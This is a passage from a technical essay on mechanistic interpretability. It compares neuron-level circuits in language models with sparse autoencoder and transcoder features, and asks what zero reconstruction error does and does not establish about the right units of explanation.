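- In a gated layer, RelP halves the slopes.

The last rule prevents double counting. If the gate side is 2 and the linear input is 3, their product is 6. The slope with respect to each factor is the other factor, so multiplying each factor by its slope gives 6 twice, for a total of 12. Halving the slopes gives 3 twice, which adds up to the actual product of 6. A neuron's final score is the change in its activation times its slope in the linearised copy.

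In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds of estimate with real activation patching. Their 100 pairs of prompts tested whether a model could work out which of two people receives an object. For feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the patching results was 0.006 for the plain gradient estimates and 0.956 for the RelP estimates.

That comparison covered the outputs of whole layers, so it doesn't show that RelP is equally accurate for single neurons. The advantage also isn't always so large. When Arora and colleagues used RelP to find circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward layers in Llama 3.1, its average error over five tasks was 0.08, the same as for a plain gradient method. Random choice had an error of 0.74. The main evidence for using RelP on neurons is therefore the agreement benchmark, where the team used the linearised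 copy only to choose neurons and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

### About 200 neurons for agreement

With RelP, Arora and colleagues reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness using about 200 neurons, or fewer than one in 2,000. They count the same neuron at two token positions as two units, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. The neuron circuits were about as small as those built from SAE features. If anything, the comparison favored the SAEs, because their circuits could also include the reconstruction error as a unit.

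In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates and nearly as small as the SAE circuits. An SAE with about four times as many features didn't produce noticeably smaller circuits in the 2B model. RelP also worked well in Llama with only one sentence from each pair, which matters because most behaviours don't come with a matching counterexample.

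Other work suggests that agreement may need even fewer neurons. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used RelP on Pythia-1B and found that 18 neurons and one attention head carry the main signal for agreement. But Pythia-1B has less than a third as many neurons as Llama-3.1-8B, and carrying the main signal is a lower standard than near-perfect faithfulness.

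Yao and colleagues also used different tests. They call a circuit necessary if setting its neurons to their average activations removes the model's preference for the right verb, which is close to what completeness measures. To test sufficiency, they replace the circuit's activations with those from the partner sentence. Suppose the model prefers "is" by 3 points after a singular subject and "are" by 3 points after a plural one. If swapping the circuit's activations leaves the model with no preference, the circuit has moved it 3 of a possible 6 points, so its sufficiency is 50%.

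The same study tracked how many neurons at the subject's position were enough to score at least 50% on both tests. Pythia-1B learned agreement within the first 2% of training. About 42 neurons were enough at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000, while accuracy changed little. The number of neurons a behaviour needs therefore varies with how training has arranged the computation in each model, and it can keep changing after the behaviour looks settled.

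Small circuits can still be hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-unit circuit for sentences with a prepositional phrase and found several neurons clearly linked to the task. One in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages, and one in layer 29 fires before forms of the verb "be". But the automated descriptions of other high-ranking neurons mention things like chemical production and the word "Times". Those neurons may have a role in agreement that the descriptions miss, or they may combine that role with other uses.

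In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, crowdworkers rated learned features as significantly more interpretable than neurons. However, this result may be weak evidence about real neurons, because such early comparisons used output coordinates instead.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Agreement is a single choice between two words. Arora and colleagues studied a behaviour with intermediate steps by asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had already found features for these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder.

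The team kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the combined scores of the five most likely next tokens. They then removed 12 neurons by hand because they were active on every dataset and at many token positions. From the remaining 257, they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted those 23 into six groups.

| Group | Neurons | What the descriptions include |
|---|---|---|
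| Capital | 6 | The idea of a capital, in English or several languages |
| State | 6 | The idea of a state, and statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Houston, and various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Contexts where the name of a capital comes next |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un", among others |

The team tested each group by steering it, which means multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state.

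Changing the strength of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 questions of the same kind. The neuron's description concerns the word "is" in text about state capitals.

The six groups match the categories that Anthropic found in a different model with a different method, which makes it less likely that either team was seeing patterns in noise. But Arora and colleagues knew the categories in advance, chose the neurons by their descriptions, and selected a steering strength for each group. The other 234 neurons, 91% of the circuit, had also passed the test for importance. So the case shows that some neurons represent recognisable steps in the model's reasoning, but not that these steps explain most of the computation.

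An experiment on addition relied less on choosing neurons by eye. The team gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and searched for neurons whose importance depended on the last digit of the answer. They found such neurons for every digit. One neuron in layer 21 had a higher importance score for a sum ending in 1 than for a sum ending in another digit in 99.9% of comparisons, where chance would be 50%.

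As a check, they searched for neurons that track the remainder after division by other numbers. They found none for 3, 7 or 9, which have no special role in decimal arithmetic, so the last-digit neurons are unlikely to be an accident of searching through many candidates.

However, the automated description of the neuron for sums ending in 1 mentions only the word "and" before lists. The team found its role because they already knew which property to look for. A researcher with only the circuit and the descriptions would probably have missed it.

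Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections are a bigger problem. Starting from the 1,000 neurons most important for agreement, the team needed about 100,000 connections to keep faithfulness above 80%. They suggest grouping related neurons and improving the descriptions, and say their later automated system does much of this.

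### Ordinary text in a mixture-of-experts model

A circuit for agreement can leave out anything the test sentences have in common. But a model predicting ordinary text has to handle grammar, topic, facts and style together, so a method of shortening the layer has to preserve all of them.

Tigges and colleagues measured this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The feed-forward layers in such a model divide most of their neurons into groups called experts. For each token, a component called the router activates a few of these experts, and the others stay off. Another group, the shared expert, is on for every token.

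The team ranked the activations in the chosen experts by strength and set the weakest 92.2% to zero, which left 320 of 4,096 neurons active per token in each layer. The language model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If the original loss were 2.0, it would rise to 2.058, and the model's probability for the correct next token would typically fall by about 6%.

This is consistent with the low explained variance of the top 10 neurons. Keeping 320 neurons is much less restrictive than keeping 10, and loss measures only the effect on predictions. Explained variance also counts activity that contributes to a layer's output without affecting the next-token prediction.

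Tigges and colleagues also report that neurons have most of their influence on the rest of the model when their activations are extreme, in roughly the top or bottom 3% of their range. That would explain why deleting weak activations does so little damage. It also makes strong activations the natural place to start when interpreting a neuron.

### What the strong activations do

To find out how many functions a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues looked at the texts that make it fire and also traced, for individual firings, which earlier neurons drove the activation and which later neurons used the result. They then grouped firings with similar connections into modes. A neuron that fires on legal and medical text might have one mode if the same neurons drive it and use its output in both, or two modes if the connections differ.

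Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Neurons with more than one mode had only a few. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

Counting modes this way is more objective than judging whether a neuron's top passages seem related. People can disagree about whether "Colorado" and "tornado" belong together, but the model's connections don't depend on their opinion. The count still requires some judgement about how similar two sets of connections must be to count as one mode. A neuron could also have one mode that no short description fits.

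The team therefore tested descriptions separately. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description, which a judge model used in several tasks. In the detection task, the judge predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

Random text makes this test fairly easy to pass. If a neuron fires only on Colorado, the description "places in the United States" is too broad. A passage about Utah would expose the mistake, but few random passages would. The 95% figure shows that the descriptions identify the right general topic, though they may be less accurate about exactly what each neuron responds to within it.

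Simulation is a harder test because the judge has to predict from a neuron's description how strongly it fires on each token. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with the simulated ones. This undid 73% of the damage that perfect simulation would have undone.

Unlike the description scores in earlier benchmarks, this result counts a mistake more heavily when the model depends more on the neuron at that token. But it applies only to strong activations, and recovering the damage from one missing neuron doesn't show what would happen if simulations replaced thousands of neurons at once, when their errors could add up.

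The agents' descriptions also helped a model write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify what makes a neuron fire most strongly, since a description that only summarised the known examples would be unlikely to lead to stronger ones.

### More neurons per token in larger models

All of these results come from one model. To test whether that model's sparsity was typical, inneratom-ai measured 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning they use all of every feed-forward layer for every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models. inneratom-ai fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than fixing the number of neurons, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep.

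In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed on each token still rose steeply.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
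| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The families cover different size ranges, which explains only some of the variation. If the count in Gemma 3 grows at a steady rate, a model four times as large needs about 2.5 times as many neurons. Granite needs only 1.4 times as many for the same increase in size.

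Part of the rise in counts may also come from the test itself. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a 2.9% increase is smaller for them in absolute terms. It is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3, but only 0.058 for one with a loss of 2. Allowing every model the same absolute increase would probably reduce the difference in counts, though it seems unlikely to remove a 20-fold gap.

The falling share suggests that large models don't become more tangled, in the sense of needing nearly all their neurons at once, and the rising count doesn't make any single neuron harder to read. But the count matters more than the share to someone who wants to check every neuron behind one prediction. At one minute per neuron, checking a single token would take about 230 hours in the smallest Gemma 3 model and nearly 4,800 in the largest.

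inneratom-ai also recalculated the figure for the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. Their 7.8% covers only the experts chosen by the router, because they left the shared expert untouched. Once its neurons are included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. The arithmetic fits a shared expert of 512 neurons in each layer, since (320 + 512)/(4,096 + 512) is about 18%.

However, some of those 512 neurons are also weak and could be removed. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed only 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss. This is higher than the original 7.8% but well below the 21.5% in the largest Gemma 3 model. The finding that most active neurons contribute little to predictions therefore still holds after the correction.

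The router may also make individual neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends only legal text to one expert, a neuron there that would respond to almost any text might look specific to law, because researchers only see it on legal text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. The result may not carry over to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which inneratom-ai hasn't yet tested, because the choice of expert in that model depends much less on which token it is processing.

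### The choice of test text

Even a correct neuron count applies only to the text on which researchers measured it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this objection to the work of Tigges and colleagues. The pseudonymous author points out that one original purpose of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so success on familiar text may mean little. A useful explanation should help researchers predict the model's behaviour better than they could by reading the prompt alone.

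testingthewaters proposes several kinds of text for further tests. They include attempts to get around a model's safety training, system prompts, strings of random words, odd tokens known to make models misbehave, and puzzles whose rules the model has to work out from the prompt. On such text, a model might rely on neurons that are usually weak, or use familiar neurons in new combinations.

There is some evidence that agreement circuits carry over to new text. Yao and colleagues found their 18-neuron circuit with sentences like "The key to the cabinet", and it also worked for other sentence structures and for natural examples from Wikipedia. But all of these are ordinary English and involve the same behaviour. No comparable check seems to exist for the 2.9% figure, although it would be simple to run. Researchers could keep the same 320 neurons per layer on each kind of text that testingthewaters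 lists and compare the rise in loss with the rise on ordinary text.

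## What zero reconstruction error establishes

The neuron counts above describe versions of a feed-forward layer that keep only some of its neurons. The complete set of neurons has no reconstruction error. Researchers who read neurons directly regard this as a major advantage, and it is a real one, though more limited than zero error suggests.

### What exactness gives

On the input (1, 2), the toy layer's three neurons add (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−3, 3), which sum to its output of (−1, 5) with nothing left over. A dictionary that rebuilt this output as (−1, 4.5) would leave out (0, 0.5), and a later neuron might depend on that part. Arora and colleagues list these leftovers among the drawbacks of learned features because they enter circuits as error terms that nobody can interpret.

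Exactness also makes experiments easier to interpret. If researchers set neuron 3's activation to zero, the layer outputs (2, 2), and any later change in the model's behaviour results from removing that neuron. Switching off a learned feature is less direct because the reconstruction is imperfect. Running the model on the reconstruction may change its behaviour even before the feature is switched off. Researchers can add the reconstruction error back in, but this also restores anything about the feature that the dictionary failed to capture.

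Reading neurons also involves no second model, which could add units that match nothing in the layer. Olah (2025), in the informal note *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can add such a unit. The layer in the example computes the absolute value of each coordinate, using one ReLU neuron for positive values and another for negative ones. A transcoder trained on varied inputs learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then replaced 5% of the training inputs with copies of a single point, which has 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 in the rest. The transcoder learned an extra unit that fires on this point and produces the layer's whole output for it. This is sparser, because one unit is active instead of three, but nothing in the layer is specific to that point.

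*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related failure in a small logical model whose workings are known. A cross-layer transcoder could match the model's behaviour while replacing a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if it also follows the same steps. A complete list of a layer's neurons, with their keys and values, follows the layer's steps because those neurons make up the layer.

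For the same reason, the perfect score is not a finding, and even the random model in the benchmark tests had it.

### Other exact units

Dividing a layer's output by neuron is also only one of many exact ways to divide it. The table lists four for the toy layer on the input (1, 2), where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the neurons' activations.

| Units | Activations | Vectors they multiply | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
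| Neurons h₁, h₂, h₃ | 1, 2, 3 | (2, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1) | (−1, 5) |
| Mixed units h₁ + h₂, h₁ − h₂, h₃ | 3, −1, 3 | (1, 0.5), (1, −0.5), (−1, 1) | (−1, 5) |
| Output coordinates | −1, 5 | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (−1, 5) |
| Lookup table | 1 | (−1, 5) | (−1, 5) |

The mixed units are exact on every input, because changing the vectors undoes the mixing. Write the activations as a column h and put the value vectors side by side in a matrix V, so that the output is Vh. For any invertible matrix A,

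Vh = (VA⁻¹)(Ah)

For any invertible matrix A, replacing the activations h with Ah and the output vectors with the columns of VA⁻¹ leaves the layer's output unchanged. The layer therefore has infinitely many sets of units that reconstruct its output exactly, and nearly all of them are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. If the two input coordinates again stand for cat faces and car fronts, neurons 1 and 2 each detect one of these. A set that includes the unit h₁ + h₂, which responds to both, can reconstruct the output equally well.

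Some experiments would not expose the mixture either. If researchers raise h₁ + h₂ by 1 and hold h₁ − h₂ fixed, both neurons rise by 0.5, and the output changes by (1, 0.5), as the mixed account predicts.

The output coordinates also reconstruct the layer's output exactly, but for a more trivial reason, since any vector is the sum of its components along the coordinate axes. There are fewer coordinates than neurons, although the axes are arbitrary.

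A lookup table does even better on the usual measures. It has one unit for each input researchers have seen, and each unit's vector is the layer's output for that input. On the three inputs from the earlier example, (1, 2), (2, −1) and (2, −2), the table has zero error and an L0 of 1, while the neurons have an L0 of 2. But the table doesn't explain how the layer produces those outputs, and it has no entry for a new input such as (1, 1), for which the neurons correctly give (0, 3).

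Accurate reconstruction isn't enough to choose between different explanations of the same data, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes. Another measure of error may have the same problem. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) measures how much the predictions of simple linear classifiers change when researchers refit them to the rebuilt activity. This distance is zero whenever the rebuilt vectors are a rotated copy of the originals, so it can't be used to distinguish one set of axes from another.

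### Why prefer the neurons

The nonlinearity gives a reason to prefer neurons to these alternatives. The toy layer computes h₁ and h₂ with one dot product and one ReLU each. No single ReLU could compute h₁ − h₂, because ReLU never returns a negative number. If each unit has to be one step in the layer's computation, the mixtures, the output coordinates and the lookup table all fail this requirement. This is the privileged-basis argument again. It is a good argument, but it depends on how the layer computes its output, and the zero error doesn't support it.

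Nor does it guarantee that a neuron means one thing, since neuron 3 fires for both cats and cars.

An older experiment on an image model supports both points. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) randomly rotated the axes of the 256 units in a late layer of AlexNet. They counted how many visual concepts had a matching unit, meaning one whose strongest activations overlapped enough with the image regions people had labelled with the concept. The rotation cut the count by 80%. If the next layer undoes the rotation, though, the network classifies every image as before. So the original axes were much easier to interpret than random ones, even though both describe the layer exactly. Bau and colleagues concluded that researchers have to measure interpretability separately from performance.

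*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) analyses theoretically when neurons should line up with meaningful variables, using networks that learn to classify data generated from known variables. With enough neurons, the best possible network recovers the variables that matter for the labels, but in general only as linear mixtures. The proof that each neuron matches one variable assumes non-negative activations, a penalty on large activations, and exactly as many neurons as variables, among other things. In the experiments, networks recovered the variables almost perfectly up to linear mixing, with or without a ReLU at the end. Neurons each matched one variable only when the network had this ReLU and the variables were sparse and non-negative.

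Most current language models don't meet these conditions. The activations in a gated layer can be negative, and if the superposition hypothesis is right, a layer has far fewer neurons than there are things to represent. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether the neurons in these models are mixtures.

A neuron can also be too large a unit. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split single neurons using only their weights. They multiplied a neuron's weight vector by the output matrix to get a score for every token, then searched for a nearby direction whose scores were concentrated on a few tokens. After masking those tokens, they searched again, up to 50 times. In the toy layer, the equivalent would be splitting neuron 3's key, (1, 1), into (1, 0) for cats and (0, 1) for cars.

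The directions were tested on texts written by a language model, some of which fitted a direction's description and some of which didn't. In the two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tested, the neuron fired significantly more strongly on the fitting texts for 71% and 58% of the directions, compared with 25% and 20% by chance. Removing a direction from the neuron's weights also suppressed the neuron's response to some texts while leaving its response to others intact. These results matter more than how well the directions add up to the original weights, because any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways.

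These input directions are consistent with Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron with unrelated triggers often writes only one concept. Researchers could count such a neuron as one unit when they study its effects and as several when they study what makes it fire.

### The error returns when researchers leave neurons out

Nobody can read every neuron behind every token, so in practice researchers work with a selection. In the toy layer, neuron 3 has the largest activation. Keeping it alone gives (−3, 3) instead of (−1, 5), a squared error of 8. The output's own squared length is 26, so the error is 8/26, or about 31%. (This is an uncentred measure, which compares the error with the output itself and not with its variation around an average.)

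The choice of neuron matters a great deal.

| Neuron kept | Output | Squared error | Share of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (−3, 3) | 8 | 0.31 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 10 | 0.38 |
| None | (0, 0) | 26 | 1 |
| 1 | (2, 0) | 34 | 1.31 |

Keeping only neuron 1 gives a larger reconstruction error than keeping no neurons, because neuron 1 raises the first coordinate by 2 and neuron 3, which lowers it again, has been dropped. The full sum is exact partly because neurons cancel each other, and a selection can keep one neuron of a cancelling pair without the other.

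Something like this may happen in real models. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons in Gemma 3 4B, and the share of variance left unexplained rose above 1, which means that using the layer's average output for every token would have been more accurate. Training a matrix to adjust the output of the remaining neurons recovered much of the lost prediction quality, but the reconstruction error stayed well above that of transcoders. With the trained matrix, the neuron account is no longer exact and requires extra training.

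Ranking neurons by activation is partly arbitrary. As Olah points out, a neuron's input and output weights can be scaled in opposite directions without changing what the layer computes. If we multiply neuron 1's key by 4 and divide its value by 4, it still adds (2, 0), but its activation becomes 4, the largest of the three, so a rule that keeps the largest activation would keep the worst neuron. Rescaling each activation by the length of the neuron's value vector removes the ambiguity. This barely changed the scores that Ye and colleagues measured, so the problem seems minor in practice.

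### Exact arithmetic and exact explanation

So far, the activations have been measured numbers. Someone who wants to understand a neuron also needs to say what the numbers mean, and that introduces another error. Suppose the description of neuron 3 is "fires on cat faces or car fronts", and a reader who has only this description predicts an activation of 2 on our input. The actual activation is 3. With the predicted value, the layer's output is

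(2, 0) + (0, 2) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (0, 4)

The squared error is 2, or 8% of the output's squared length, although the account still includes every neuron. In general, if a description predicts pᵢ where the activation is hᵢ, the error is

Σᵢ (hᵢ − pᵢ) vᵢ

Zero reconstruction error means that this sum is zero when pᵢ is the measured activation, so the arithmetic is exact. For an explanation to be exact, the sum would have to be zero when pᵢ comes from the description. Nobody has such an explanation for a whole layer of a language model.

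Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how large this kind of error can be in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features on one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M and had a language model describe each feature. They gave a second model a description and a text, and had it rate from 0 to 10 how strongly the feature should be active on the last token. They then rescaled the ratings to each feature's usual activation range and replaced the real activations with the 32 largest results.

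With its real activations, the transcoder already reduced the model's performance to about that of a version trained on 25% of the data. With predicted activations, the figure fell to between 10% and 15%, about the same as setting the layer's output to zero.

False alarms, meaning features predicted to be active when they were off, were the main cause. Only 32 features are active on each token, so a false alarm rate of just 1% would add about 330 wrong features. The actual rate was around 20%, or roughly 6,500 features per token. Rescaling removed many of these false alarms but also many correct predictions.

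These were learned features in a small model, studied with 2025 tools. Descriptions of learned features usually score higher than descriptions of neurons. Descriptions have improved since then, but Tigges and colleagues simulated only one neuron at a time, and no one seems to have published the same test for all the neurons in a layer at once. Until someone does, comparing zero error for neurons with, say, 30% for a dictionary means comparing the best case for one method with a partial result for the other. A fairer comparison would count the same kinds of error for both methods.

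| What the account contains | Error with neurons | Error with a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| All units, measured activations | None | Reconstruction |
| A few units, measured activations | Omitted neurons | Reconstruction and omitted features |
| A few units, activations predicted from descriptions | Omitted neurons and wrong predictions | Reconstruction, omitted features and wrong predictions |

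The last row is closest to what people mean by understanding a layer. A dictionary starts at a disadvantage there because it always has some reconstruction error. But its total error could still be lower if its units are fewer and easier to predict.

### Does Occam's razor favour neurons?

Ye and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor. They argue that if neurons and learned features are about equally interpretable, researchers should use neurons, because this avoids a second model and the computation, biases or invented features it may add.

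This counts simplicity in assumptions. Another way is to count the length of the explanation. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone else, and prefer the code that needs the fewest bits for a given error. For a dictionary of D features with L0 active at a time, they estimate the length per token as at most about

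L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where B is the number of bits for one activation and log₂ D is the number needed to say which feature it belongs to. With 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per activation, a GPT-2 SAE needs 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 coordinates of the original vector takes 5,376. The SAE's code is lossy, however, and captures 93% of the variance.

The same formula gives a rough comparison for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B that Ye and colleagues tested. Neuron and coordinate activations need an eighth bit for the sign. A complete list needs no labels because its order is fixed.

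| Account of one token | Approximate bits | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| All 9,216 neurons | 73,700 | 1 |
| All 2,304 output coordinates | 18,400 | 1 |
| SAE, about 100 of 16,384 features | 2,100 | 0.699 |
| Top 10 neurons | 210 | 0.160 |

By this measure, the exact neuron account is about 35 times as long as the SAE's and four times as long as a list of the output. Keeping only 10 neurons makes the account very short but loses most of the variance. The neuron account would match the SAE's if about 100 neurons could explain 70% of the variance, and would be longer if that took many more. The comparison leaves out the neurons' keys, which also show how the layer produced its output.

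The description length has to include the dictionary itself, or a lookup table will have a shorter description than an SAE. Identifying one of a billion stored outputs takes only 30 bits, but storing each output takes 5,376 bits in GPT-2, and each is used only once. An SAE's 25,000 vectors take about 134 million bits in total, or 0.13 bits per token when shared across a billion tokens.

A short approximate account can also contain more understanding than a long exact one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made this precise in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They studied tiny transformers, with attention but no feed-forward layer, that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They wrote computer-assisted proofs that a model reaches at least a certain accuracy, and compared the proofs' lengths.

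| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every possible input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Use its division into three separate paths | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Also use how those paths work | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The longest proof establishes the model's exact accuracy without using any knowledge of how the model works. The middle proof uses knowledge of which parts of the model matter, which makes it about four million times shorter, and the accuracy it establishes is less than five percentage points lower. A complete list of neuron activations shows the layer's intermediate steps, unlike the longest proof, but it has the same weakness because anyone can produce it without understanding the model.

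Some of the experiment's short proofs guaranteed almost nothing. When Gross and colleagues couldn't describe the structure of a leftover error, they had to assume that it did as much harm as possible, and the worst-case error grew quickly as they combined parts of the model. A dictionary's reconstruction error can therefore ruin a guarantee even if it is small on average. Bit counts understate how much the neurons' lack of an error term matters to someone who needs certainty about rare failures.

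Occam's razor therefore favours neurons only if they are equally good at what the explanation is for, which the benchmark results don't establish.

### What else would have to hold

If zero error can't show that neurons are the right units, the claim needs other evidence, including sparsity. On the three toy inputs, the neurons have an average L0 of 2 and the mixed units 2.67, so selecting for sparsity would favor the neurons. Zhou and Klindt also prove that the compressed-sensing argument for SAEs can apply to trained networks if only a few variables are active at a time and the network mixes them in a way that keeps every such combination distinct.

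But an SAE can be too sparse, as the lookup table shows. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest SAE's features looked like whole digits from the training set, and the densest SAE's looked like small fragments or points. The SAE with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes, which could be reused in several digits.

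The units should also play the causal role that the explanation gives them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of why matching the output isn't enough. A model copies its input, 0 or 1, into two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A always gives the right output, as does a circuit with only B or with both. Looking for the smallest circuit doesn't settle which is right, because the circuits with only A and only B are the same size. Researchers can tell the circuits apart only by changing a single node. If the input is 0 and they set B to 1, the model outputs 1, but the circuit with only A still predicts 0. Only the circuit with both nodes passes every such test.

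Neurons are well suited to these tests because researchers can change them in the model itself. But interventions may establish a neuron's causal effect without establishing its meaning. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that small trained networks contained many different circuits that passed strict causal tests, and that a single circuit often had several valid interpretations.

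Descriptions then have to predict what a unit does on text that wasn't used to write them, including when the unit does not activate. The false positives in Paulo and Belrose's results show how demanding this is. People should also be able to combine the descriptions. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that an explanation is usable only if people can understand each unit separately and then put together what they have learned. The vectors that neurons contribute do add up, but descriptions of single neurons would still miss a concept spread thinly over hundreds of them.

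Finally, the meaning should be stable. A neuron's weights don't depend on a researcher's random seed, which is a clear advantage over a dictionary that might change when retrained. But a neuron's apparent meaning can vary with the strength of its activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether a model could tell one unit's examples from another's. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the full range. Neurons also recurred less reliably than learned features when Bricken and colleagues retrained their one-layer language model.

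## Whether lower reconstruction error means truer features

Researchers rely on reconstruction error more when they work with dictionaries than when they defend neurons. They train SAEs to reduce it, then compare designs by plotting it against L0 and prefer the one with less error at the same L0. This method is sound only if lower error comes with features closer to the model's own. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the most direct tests use artificial data. Researchers choose the features themselves, add them together to make activations, and check whether an SAE finds them.

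### When mixed features beat the correct ones

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, used 50 features whose vectors were all at right angles to one another in a 100-dimensional space. An average input contained 11 features, and some features tended to occur together or to avoid each other. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the features exactly, but with an L0 of 5, every learned feature was a mixture.

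An SAE built by hand from the correct vectors, and also limited to an L0 of 5, had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained SAE with the mixed features had an error of 2.73. At any L0 below 11, a plot of error against L0 would lead researchers to reject the correct dictionary.

A smaller example shows why. Features A and B have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). A occurs alone on 10% of inputs, B alone on 10%, and both together on 10%, compared with 4% if they were independent. The SAE has two learned features but can use only one per input.

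| Features present | Input | Squared error, correct vectors | Squared error, B's vector changed to (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.36 |
| A and B | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.04 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.40 |

With the correct vectors, the SAE has to leave out a whole feature whenever A and B are both present. If B's vector leans towards A, one active feature can rebuild most of both, though this adds a smaller error when B occurs alone. Turning the vector by a small angle t (in radians) lowers the error by about 2t when both are present and raises it by only about t² when B occurs alone. Training therefore moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved a general version of this, and saw it happen in a five-feature model when they set the L0 to 1.8 instead of the true 2.

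Features that rarely occur together cause the opposite problem, in which a learned feature picks up a negative component of another feature. A feature for French poetry might subtract a little of "Harry Potter" because the two seldom appear in the same text.

An L0 that is too high also produces mixtures, but it does less damage. With an L0 of 18, the SAE still learned many of the 50 features correctly. Lowering the L0 to 11 during training repaired an SAE whose L0 had started too high, but raising it to 11 didn't fully repair one whose L0 had started too low.

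Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. To check this, they suggest measuring how much the contribution vectors overlap, since mixing the same features into many vectors makes them more alike. In the toy model, the overlap was smallest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B, SAEs also do best on sparse probing at the L0 this method selects. But the method assumes that a model has a correct number of active features per token. If a model has both broad and narrow versions of a concept, as the base64 features in Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries suggest, there may be no single correct number.

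### Does the ranking hold on larger artificial data?

The toy model has few features and no crowding. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) repeated the test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Many of the features formed hierarchies. For example, a feature for golden retrievers could be active only when the feature for dogs was active.

Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the highest explained variance but recovered the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs recovered them best, despite poor explained variance. Packing the same features into fewer dimensions raised the matching-pursuit SAEs' explained variance but worsened their recovery. When many features share few dimensions, a few wrong vectors can often add up to nearly the right sum, and a more flexible method of choosing vectors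 finds more of these accidental matches.

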